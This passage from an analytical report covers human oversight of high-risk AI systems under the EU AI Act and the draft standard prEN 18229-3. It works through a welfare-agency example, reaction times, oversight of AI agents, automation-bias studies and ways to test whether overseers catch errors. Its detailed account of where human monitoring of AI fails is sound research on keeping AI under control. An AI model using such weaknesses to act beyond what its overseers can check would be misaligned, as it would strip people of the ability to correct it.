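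The agency can do better than a random sample for the same money. Suppose the system flags 400 of the 20,000 payments for suspension. If the agency releases the other 19,600 without review and has a case handler check each suspension before it takes effect, it reviews as many outputs as in the 2% sample and can stop wrongful suspensions before anyone loses income. Even at six minutes each, 400 reviews take only five people. The agency would still miss payments that it should have stopped, but it could look for those with a small sample. Since Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, it makes sense to assign most of the staff to the suspensions, because a wrongful one would leave someone unable to pay the rent.

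Retrospective review also depends on logs. Part 1 of the framework, which covers logging, has clauses on storage and retention, and on events that help the deployer monitor the system. Without a log of which record led to a flag, a reviewer could see that a payment had stopped but not why.

### Reaction time and the limits of intervention

The clauses on timing matter most for whether people control the system. Clause 5.2.2 is headed "Reaction timeframe" and clause 5.2.4 "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". An overseer can only prevent a harm if

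*time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm occurs*

For many office systems, real-time intervention is infeasible only because someone designed the system to act at once. The duty officer's system, for example, instructs the bank within seconds. If she needs two minutes to review a claim, she is always too late, however good her training and her screen. If the company changed the software to collect suspensions overnight and send them to the bank at noon, she would have the whole morning to review the same output.

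In other uses the speed is essential. Protective equipment on a power grid may have to disconnect a line within a fraction of a second, and requiring it to wait for a person would endanger people. A standard that covers every kind of high-risk system has to allow for such cases, so a clause on infeasibility is sensible in itself.

The clause could let a provider rely on retrospective review if the provider shows that real-time intervention is infeasible. People would then oversee the system without being able to change any decision before it took effect. The clause could instead treat infeasibility as a reason to restrict the system, for example by letting it propose suspensions but not carry them out. The heading is compatible with both. The first approach would move the standard well away from human control and reward companies for building systems that act too fast to stop.

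The Act limits how lenient the clause can be. The words "when technically feasible" qualify only the built-in measures in Article 14(3), not the general requirement of effective oversight in Article 14(1). A provider who shows that nobody can step in in time has explained why one measure is missing but must still show that the remaining measures are effective.

Clause 5.2.5, "Overload and conflict", may affect timing too. An overseer with a thousand alerts on her screen notices each one later. It is unclear from the heading whether the drafters mean too many alerts, too many files or contradictory instructions. The answer would matter to the case handler, who receives eighty flags a day.

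### Where oversight ranks among risk controls

If an overseer cannot act in time, something else has to protect the claimant. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, has a clause on the "hierarchy of risk control". Article 9(5) of the Act sets out such a hierarchy. The provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add measures to control the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

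If a system confuses old and new addresses, the company would first fix the matching. If some confusion remained, it could make the system hold any suspension based only on an address. It would also tell the agency about the weakness. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, counts human oversight among the external risk controls that a provider must implement and verify as part of risk management. On that view, a case handler handles the risks that good design could not remove, and a company should not rely on her to catch matching errors it could have fixed.

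The hierarchy does not define how much risk is acceptable. prEN 18228 requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Part of an annex covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. The Commission left the standards bodies to decide how many wrongful suspensions are tolerable, and the draft in turn leaves that decision to the software company, at least initially. The company must record its answer, which allows an authority to challenge it, but claimants are not guaranteed a part in the decision.

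JTC 21 sent this draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists 30 March 2027 as its publication date. The two standards depend on each other, because the clauses on oversight begin with "risk-management integration" and the identification of risk scenarios. To apply the oversight standard properly, a company will first need a settled method for deciding which risks its overseers are meant to reduce.

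### AI agents

AI agents make the timing problem harder. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching records or sending messages, with little or no human input between them. No heading in prEN 18229-3 mentions agents. But its scope, as BSI reproduces it, covers human oversight of AI systems in general, in any sector, so an agent in a high-risk use would fall under it.

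Suppose the agency replaces its flagging software with an agent. For each suspicious claim, the agent queries the bank, compares addresses, updates the file, writes to the claimant and suspends the payment. If the agent takes ten actions per claim, a case handler who must approve each action and has eighty claims a day would receive 800 requests, one every 36 seconds. She would probably start approving them without checking them. If she instead gives the agent permission for the whole claim in advance, she moves from controlling each action to monitoring the agent, and the agency's paperwork may not record that change.

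Some of Article 14's terms are hard to apply to agents, although it does not exclude them. The overseer must be able to interpret, override and reverse the system's "output". It is debatable whether an agent's output is each action or only the final result. If it is each action, the case handler again has 800 decisions a day to oversee. If it is only the final result, she may find a correct suspension at the end of the file and never learn that the agent read bank data it did not need.

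Reversal also has limits, since the agency can restore a payment or correct an address but can't take back a letter that accuses someone of fraud. Stopping the agent may also leave a task half done, for instance with the old address deleted and the new one not yet entered. A safe state for an agent therefore has to include a record of what it has already done and a way to finish or undo it.

A workable arrangement would sort the agent's actions by how they could affect the claimant. The agent could compare records on its own, within limits enforced by the software. It could also update the file, if the system keeps the old version and someone reviews a sample of the changes. Suspending payments and sending letters that allege fraud would need a case handler's decision. She would then have two decisions per claim, or 160 a day, which would take her whole shift at three minutes each. If the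 agency wanted her to read the file first, it would still need more staff or fewer claims per person.

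## How well do people oversee automated systems?

Every arrangement in the draft standard relies at some point on a person noticing when the system is wrong. For decades, researchers have tested how well people do this, at first mainly in aviation and more recently with radiologists, recruiters, programmers and civil servants. The results vary a good deal but give little support to the idea that a trained person with an override button will catch most errors.

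### Missed errors

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed two problems that researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency is poor monitoring, such as checking an automated process too rarely. Automation bias can mean following a wrong recommendation or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The review attributes both problems to how people divide their limited attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to the one the machine seems to be handling. On this account, a case handler who also answers the phone will attend least to the flags that look routine. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and simple practice or training does not remove them.

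Later experiments measured how large the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

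| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The figures do not apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated. The researchers also chose its error rate of 30%. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not reading with AI and reading without it, so part of the gap may come from the help given by the right suggestions.

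AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers first interpreted 60 cases alone and six weeks later used a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less. But when the tool marked something harmless as suspicious, readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The study is small, and the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than would be acceptable in a clinic.

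At the welfare agency, a missed cancer corresponds to a fraudulent claim that the software never flags, so the case handler never sees it. A false alarm corresponds to a wrong flag, which is the error that hurts claimants. Chen's readers handled false alarms fairly well, but in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a level of suspicion. New staff at the agency may therefore be the most likely to confirm a wrong flag.

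Research on current AI agents shows the same weakness outside medicine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed an automatic check, with a comment describing the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one requirement in the task description. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

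Participants readily noticed the visible failures but repaired the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself. Advanced programmers repaired the defect in 57% of tasks and beginners in 17%, but these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this pattern holds elsewhere, knowledge of benefit law would help a case handler more than familiarity with the software.

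### Advice that fits a stereotype

People do not follow all advice equally. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments on this in 2023. Participants judged teachers' performance using a prediction that contradicted other evidence in the file. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the human expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but it also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person, participants followed it more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. An example is a prediction that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform badly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this pattern selective adherence.

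Their third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and the stereotype effect did not clearly reappear. The officials took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm to select families for investigation. Public attention to the scandal may have made them more careful, in which case the result might not hold at other times. Officials may also be less prone to the effect than the general public.

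Laux and Ruschemeier list this work among the demonstrations of automation bias, although the first two experiments found none. The second experiment did find a problem, but one that an agency would have more trouble detecting. Suppose a case handler reads every file and dismisses a fair number of flags, but gives the benefit of the doubt mainly to claimants with Dutch surnames. Her override rate would look healthy, and the agency would find the problem only if it compared her decisions across groups.

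### Do people correct a biased system?

The JRC, the Commission's scientific service, tested directly whether overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), built the experiment in three steps:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany took the role of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job, and received money in a game where they could choose how much to pay back, which stood for repaying a loan.
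2. The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants, twelve times over. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair AI, and a third had advice from the generic one. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

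The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias. The generic AI, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, turned the gender bias against women and led to discrimination against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

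The professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. They picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the AI's grades were two points apart. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had. The advice changed the overall pattern of decisions, but the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it.

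The experiment gave participants a reason to discriminate. It paid them for an applicant's performance, not for fairness, and the generic AI predicted performance slightly better in the researchers' tests. An agency that rewards staff for recovering money would create a similar incentive. The experiment was otherwise far from real work, since the professionals never met an applicant and each earned only a few euros. In interviews, 13 of them saw the experiment as relevant to their jobs but criticised how it graded applicants.

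A 2025 hiring experiment at the University of Washington also found that people's choices reflected the bias in an AI system's recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations. That is a modest improvement, and a welfare agency could hardly expect a single test to affect its staff's decisions for years.

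### When people and AI do better together

Individual experiments may be unusual, so their average is informative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

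*g = (average result of the combination − average result of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation*

A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. A negative value means that the combination did worse than the comparison.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
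| The better of the two, in decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The exception was tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

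In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as at the welfare agency. Explanations and displayed confidence levels, which designers often add to help overseers, made no significant difference on average. But the results varied widely between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined account for only part of the variation. The experiments also predate today's AI systems. If AI now outperforms people at more tasks, the last row of the table would apply more often. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers in the field, draws on work up to 2025 and still concludes that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

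A lower average score does not always mean worse oversight under Article 14, because the article concerns risks to people rather than accuracy in general. Suppose the agency's system flags 400 claims, 300 correctly and 100 wrongly. A case handler drops 60 of the wrong flags but also 80 of the correct ones. The share of claims decided correctly falls from 75% to 70%, so in an experiment her review would count as making decisions worse. But the number of people wrongly suspended falls from 100 to 40. Whether that is worth 80 missed cases of fraud or error is a value judgment that a combined accuracy score hides.

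### Good advice ignored and bad advice caught

People also reject automated advice they should have taken, which researchers call under-reliance or algorithm aversion. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that aversion described the professionals they studied better than automation bias did. Susanne Gaube and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint on medical imaging that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. Training that only warns staff against trusting the machine could therefore make oversight worse. A case handler who has learned to distrust every flag might dismiss justified ones and, if the system also clears claimants, might investigate people it had rightly cleared.

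Oversight sometimes works well. In-Mind cites, as a promising example, a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some calls. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This is one of the closest parallels to the welfare agency, and it comes from real work. The workers had an advantage that many overseers lack, since they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records themselves.

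Evidence from breast screening is more mixed. In many countries two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes what happened when AI did the first reading. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. Some suspicion of the AI seems to have helped. Final accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold and the readers' extra vigilance did not make up for them.

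The largest improvement in recent work comes from redesigning the whole process, not only the human role. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared two versions of an AI system that carries out social science research, from choosing a hypothesis to drafting conclusions. One version was unconstrained. The other limited the language models to reasoning, used ordinary software for the data and calculations, and required a person to decide at three points before the work could continue. Across 280 complete runs, the unconstrained version produced critical failures in 72% of cases and the organised version in 16%. A further 80 runs, which tested the parts separately, suggest that the software and the human decisions each helped. For a welfare agency, the equivalent would be to let fixed rules compare dates and addresses, and to have a case handler decide at a few points where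 she can still change the outcome.

### Loss of skill

Overseers may get worse at catching errors over time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, people lose the practice they need to step in if it fails.

The best-known recent evidence comes from a Polish study that Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations that the doctors performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a drop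 of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Critics doubted that lost skill was the cause. The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of examinations rose sharply after AI was introduced, and tired doctors may miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors might instead have lost motivation or concentration when the AI they were used to was switched off, which might be easier to reverse. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period would help separate these explanations.

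Evidence from other occupations is thinner. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve AI users before their experiment, and one said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI. At the welfare agency, the loss of skill might be greatest among new staff. A case handler who has only read flagged files may never learn what an ordinary claim looks like, which would make it hard for her to recognise a wrong flag.

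### A fatal crash and a job centre

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road.

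The operator had the power and the time to intervene but, in Sterz and colleagues' terms, lacked self-control. The NTSB also faulted Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and not adequately addressing complacency. Months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The accident is consistent with what Parasuraman and Manzey had described eight years before the crash, though a single accident cannot show how often safety operators fail.

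Oversight by officials can fail much less visibly. In 2014 Polish job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A computer calculated each person's profile from their answers in an interview, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks did so in only 0.58% of cases. It attributed this partly to lack of time and to fear of having to justify a change to superiors. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

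The Polish figure suggests rubber-stamping but, as with the clerk who confirms all eighty flags, the rate alone does not prove it. Three imaginary agencies that each receive 1,000 flags show how much the same rate can conceal:

| | Wrong flags | Flags dropped | Wrong flags among those dropped | Wrong flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Agency B | 300 | 10 | 10 | 290 |
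| Agency C | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Agencies A and B both have an override rate of 1%, but one catches every error and the other almost none. Agency C overrides ten times as often as A, in exact proportion to its errors, but it overrides the wrong flags and misses most of the real mistakes. A short questionnaire is unlikely to have placed more than 99% of Polish jobseekers correctly, so suspicion is reasonable in that case. However, clerks may have influenced some profiles earlier by how they entered a person's answers, which would not appear as overrides.

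### Why overseers fail

Laux and Ruschemeier stress that automation bias has individual, motivational and organisational causes as well as technical ones. Several of these causes usually contribute at once.

**Rare errors.** People searching for something rare miss it more often than people searching for something common, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that accurate computer aids reduce the effect, but that people miss more cancers when the aid is wrong. As a system improves, its remaining errors therefore become harder for the overseer to find. People also quickly become less watchful when a system succeeds repeatedly. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These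 numbers are small, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for task difficulty.

**Time pressure.** Programmers and case handlers who are behind schedule can easily save time by spending less of it checking work that looks finished. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted to being "more mindless" when in a rush. AI assistance can also take up time. In Chen's mammography study, readers needed a median of 25 seconds for a case with no AI prompts and 34 seconds for a case with four or more.

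An overseer can correct an output only if she knows something that the system does not, or can work out the answer independently. The Allegheny call workers could do this, but a case handler who sees only a score cannot. Feedback matters too. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. In the coding experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

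More information is not always enough, however, since the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had the whole image in front of them. Warnings have often failed too. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. The JRC's professionals knew that their AI might discriminate, and the programmers knew that the automatic check was incomplete. Knowing about a general weakness did not reliably lead people to find a particular error in any of these cases. This suggests that an on-screen notice may be a poor way to meet the Act's duty on automation bias.

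**Incentives and blame.** Laux names lack of competence and harmful incentives as main reasons why overseers fail. These incentives need not be financial. The bank and personnel staff the JRC interviewed saw their role as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even where their own view of fairness differed. Overseers also risk more blame for overriding a system than for following it. If a case handler dismisses a fraud flag and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the decision is attributed to her. If she confirms a wrong flag, she can say that the system recommended it, and the claimant may never complain. A cautious employee would therefore confirm flags even if she had no bias towards machines.

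These causes call for different remedies. A better screen, for example, will not help someone who has too little time to review her files, and neither will more time if she is afraid of her manager. In a survey of oversight policies published in 2022, Ben Green concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the functions that such policies assign to them. He therefore demands that institutions justify their oversight with evidence.

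### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Programmers repaired 39% of silent defects, and inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI's advice was wrong, but these rates can't be applied to benefit claims. The researchers planted the errors, chose their number and usually made sure each one had a clear answer. In a welfare office, officials may disagree about whether a claimant who reported a new job three weeks late was dishonest or confused.

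Some differences between laboratories and real offices probably make oversight worse in offices. Laboratory participants often encounter errors in a third of cases or more, while an overseer at work may see hundreds of correct outputs in a row. Overseers may also do the job for years, whereas experiments last hours. Participants have few other duties during a session, and the 2010 review associates complacency with competing tasks.

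In other ways, officials are better placed than participants in an experiment. They can phone the claimant, ask a colleague or put a file aside until the next day. They know the consequences are real, and over months they may learn where a system tends to fail, if somebody tells them how their cases turned out. The Allegheny study suggests that experienced staff with independent information can reject a faulty score. Staff without time or backing will rarely try to, judging by the evidence from Polish job centres. Neither finding comes from a controlled experiment, so the reasons for the difference remain uncertain.

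People add most where they are better than the system. This finding seems the most likely to transfer to other settings, since it rests on many experiments with different tasks and participants. A case handler is unlikely to beat software at comparing thousands of addresses, and asking her to repeat that comparison wastes her time. She may well be better at understanding why two addresses differ, for example because the claimant has moved into a women's shelter and deliberately kept the new address out of the records.

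## Can anyone test whether oversight works, and who must deal with automation bias?

A welfare agency that wants to know whether its case handlers improve on the system has to count the errors they correct and also the errors they add. Let

- *e* be the AI's error rate,
- *h* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects,
- *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes.

Without an overseer, the share of wrong outcomes is *e*. With her it is *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, so she lowers the total only if

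*e·h > (1 − e)·f*

Suppose the system flags 10,000 claims and 5% of the flags are wrong. The case handlers drop 40% of the wrong flags (*h*) and 3% of the justified ones (*f*). They correct 200 of the 500 errors but add 285 by dropping justified flags, so errors rise from 500 to 585. To break even, they would have to keep *f* at or below about 2.1%. This limit gets stricter as the system improves. If only 1% of flags were wrong and *h* stayed the same, it would fall to 0.4%.

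### When some errors matter more

The formula treats all errors alike, but a wrong flag that nobody catches may cost a family its income, while a justified flag that a case handler drops costs the agency money. If a missed error does *w* times as much harm as a false correction, oversight reduces harm when

*w·e·h > (1 − e)·f*

With the figures above, this is true once *w* exceeds about 1.4. If a missed error counts five times as much, total harm falls from 2,500 units to 1,785. The same case handlers' results are therefore worse by one measure and better by the other. The agency should choose the weight before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that makes its oversight look good.

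The overseer's results also depend on how readily she intervenes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse her task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain its two main quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell signal from noise, here wrong flags from justified ones. The decision criterion is how much evidence she needs before she responds. A case handler who becomes more suspicious of the flags without learning anything new changes only her criterion, so she drops more flags of both kinds.

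In the table, her sensitivity is the same as in the example and only her criterion changes. The figures come from the standard model, in which the evidence for each kind of flag follows a normal distribution and both distributions have the same width.

| Case handler | Wrong flags dropped | Justified flags dropped | Total errors | Harm if a missed error counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
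| Reluctant to intervene | 100 | 64 | 464 | 2,064 |
| As in the example | 200 | 285 | 585 | 1,785 |
| Eager to intervene | 300 | 805 | 1,005 | 1,805 |

A test that reported only how many wrong flags each case handler caught would rank the eager one first, even though she more than doubles the number of errors. So any useful test has to report both *h* and *f*.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. It distinguishes three levels of ambition. At the lowest, people take over when the AI fails, and at the next they detect its errors. At the highest, called synergy, people also leave good outputs alone, and may do better together with the AI than either would alone. A provider that claims its oversight is effective should say which level it means, because a low *f* is essential only for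 synergy.

### What a checklist can prove

In their 2025 position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum expect methods for checking compliance with Article 14 to range from simple checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works.

Their sample checklist items stay close to the wording of the Act. An auditor would ask whether the overseer knows about her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes similar checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions.

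Such a list proves that the parts of an oversight arrangement exist, but the clerk who confirms eighty flags a day without reading the files could pass every item. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that one could always extend a checklist with more items about the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts. It is also unclear how often auditors should repeat the check. If the standards stay vague, a provider can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

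Checklists have advantages, though. An auditor can discover in an afternoon that an override is missing or that the overseer lacks the authority to use it, and doesn't need an experiment to show that such an arrangement can't work. Checklists also don't require prior agreement on which flags were wrong. Small companies can afford them, and two auditors are likely to reach the same result, which matters because most providers assess themselves.

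Filling in a form can also uncover unnoticed faults. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that the two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. A failed checklist is therefore good evidence that oversight is inadequate, though completing one is only weak evidence that oversight works.

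### What an empirical test involves

An empirical test would estimate *h* and *f* directly. Overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded which bad outputs they noticed and whether they overrode the outputs they should have. Researchers could also compare designs, for instance by showing half the case handlers the conflicting records and the other half only a fraud score.

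While the Act was still a proposal, a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine wanted the conformity assessment to include randomised trials of this kind. The researcher argued that if people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in its current form. The final Act does not require such trials.

Cost is one reason oversight is hard to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that the tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that a reliable answer often takes several studies. The results may not carry over to another agency, or to the same agency after a software update or a change of staff. Their paper and a later version of it, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, both leave open how often testers should repeat their work.

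Case handlers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Planting false outputs in ordinary work avoids this, but the agency must make sure that no real claimant loses money because of one. People may also leave a wrong output alone simply because they dislike changing someone else's decision, so the tester needs a comparison to identify automation bias.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, addressed this second problem with a grading experiment. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, and were told at random that the score came from a person or from an AI system. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers took part and were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from AI. Only the label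 differed, so the researchers could attribute the difference in corrections to it. An agency could copy this design by telling some case handlers that a colleague had raised the flag.

The rarer wrong flags are, the longer it takes to test oversight. To estimate an *h* of about 40% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 92 wrong flags. If 5% of flags are wrong, the tester needs about 1,840 flags in total, which would take one case handler 23 days at eighty a day. If 1% are wrong, the tester needs about 9,200 flags, or 115 days' work. Someone must also establish independently which flags were wrong.

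Planting more errors makes the test shorter but probably also easier, because people find common errors more readily than rare ones. The wording on the screen can also affect the results. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that changing how a computer aid gave its recommendations affected how well people detected rare cancers in mammograms. A test with one version of the screen may therefore not be valid for the next version.

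A test showing that oversight works can go out of date when the AI system improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on motivating overseers. As errors become rarer, the pay needed to keep people consistently checking rises sharply, because they spend nearly all their effort on correct outputs.

**Suitable participants.** A software company may find it easiest to recruit volunteers online, but they may behave differently from case handlers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who have no stake in the task and earn more by working fast. All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The sample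 is small, and experts can also show automation bias on familiar tasks, as the radiologists who followed wrong advice on mammograms did. Still, the pattern suggests that a test with the wrong participants could make oversight look worse than it is.

**Thresholds.** Once the agency has its figures, someone must decide whether they are good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes that "safe enough" has no ground truth, meaning no independently correct answer to compare a result with. The formula sets a lower limit, because oversight that adds more harm than it removes can hardly count as effective. How far above that limit an agency should be is a value judgement.

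Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. The choice of method could also depend on the possible harm. A system that can stop a family's income would need a measured *h* and *f* even if its checklist were complete, while a checklist and an occasional sample might be enough for systems with milder effects.

### Why the Act names automation bias

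Automation bias lowers *h*, because an overseer who relies too much on the system leaves its errors uncorrected. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU provision that explicitly names a cognitive bias, and they wonder why the legislator chose only this one.

The drafting history does little to clarify the clause, which was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. An opinion of the European Parliament referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but recital 73 of the final Act no longer mentions this.

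One possible reason, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, is that the legislator was willing to tolerate human errors as long as they do not shift power to the machine. A case handler who drops a justified flag has made a mistake, but she has made the decision herself. In terms of the formula, Article 14(4)(b) addresses a low *h* but not a high *f*.

Because of this one-sidedness, a company could try to comply by making overseers distrust everything the system produces, for instance by displaying a warning next to every flag that it may be wrong. The extra mistakes would harm the agency and might harm claimants whom the system had correctly cleared. Psychologists do not yet understand well how automation bias and algorithm aversion interact, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

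### Why "remain aware" is a weak duty

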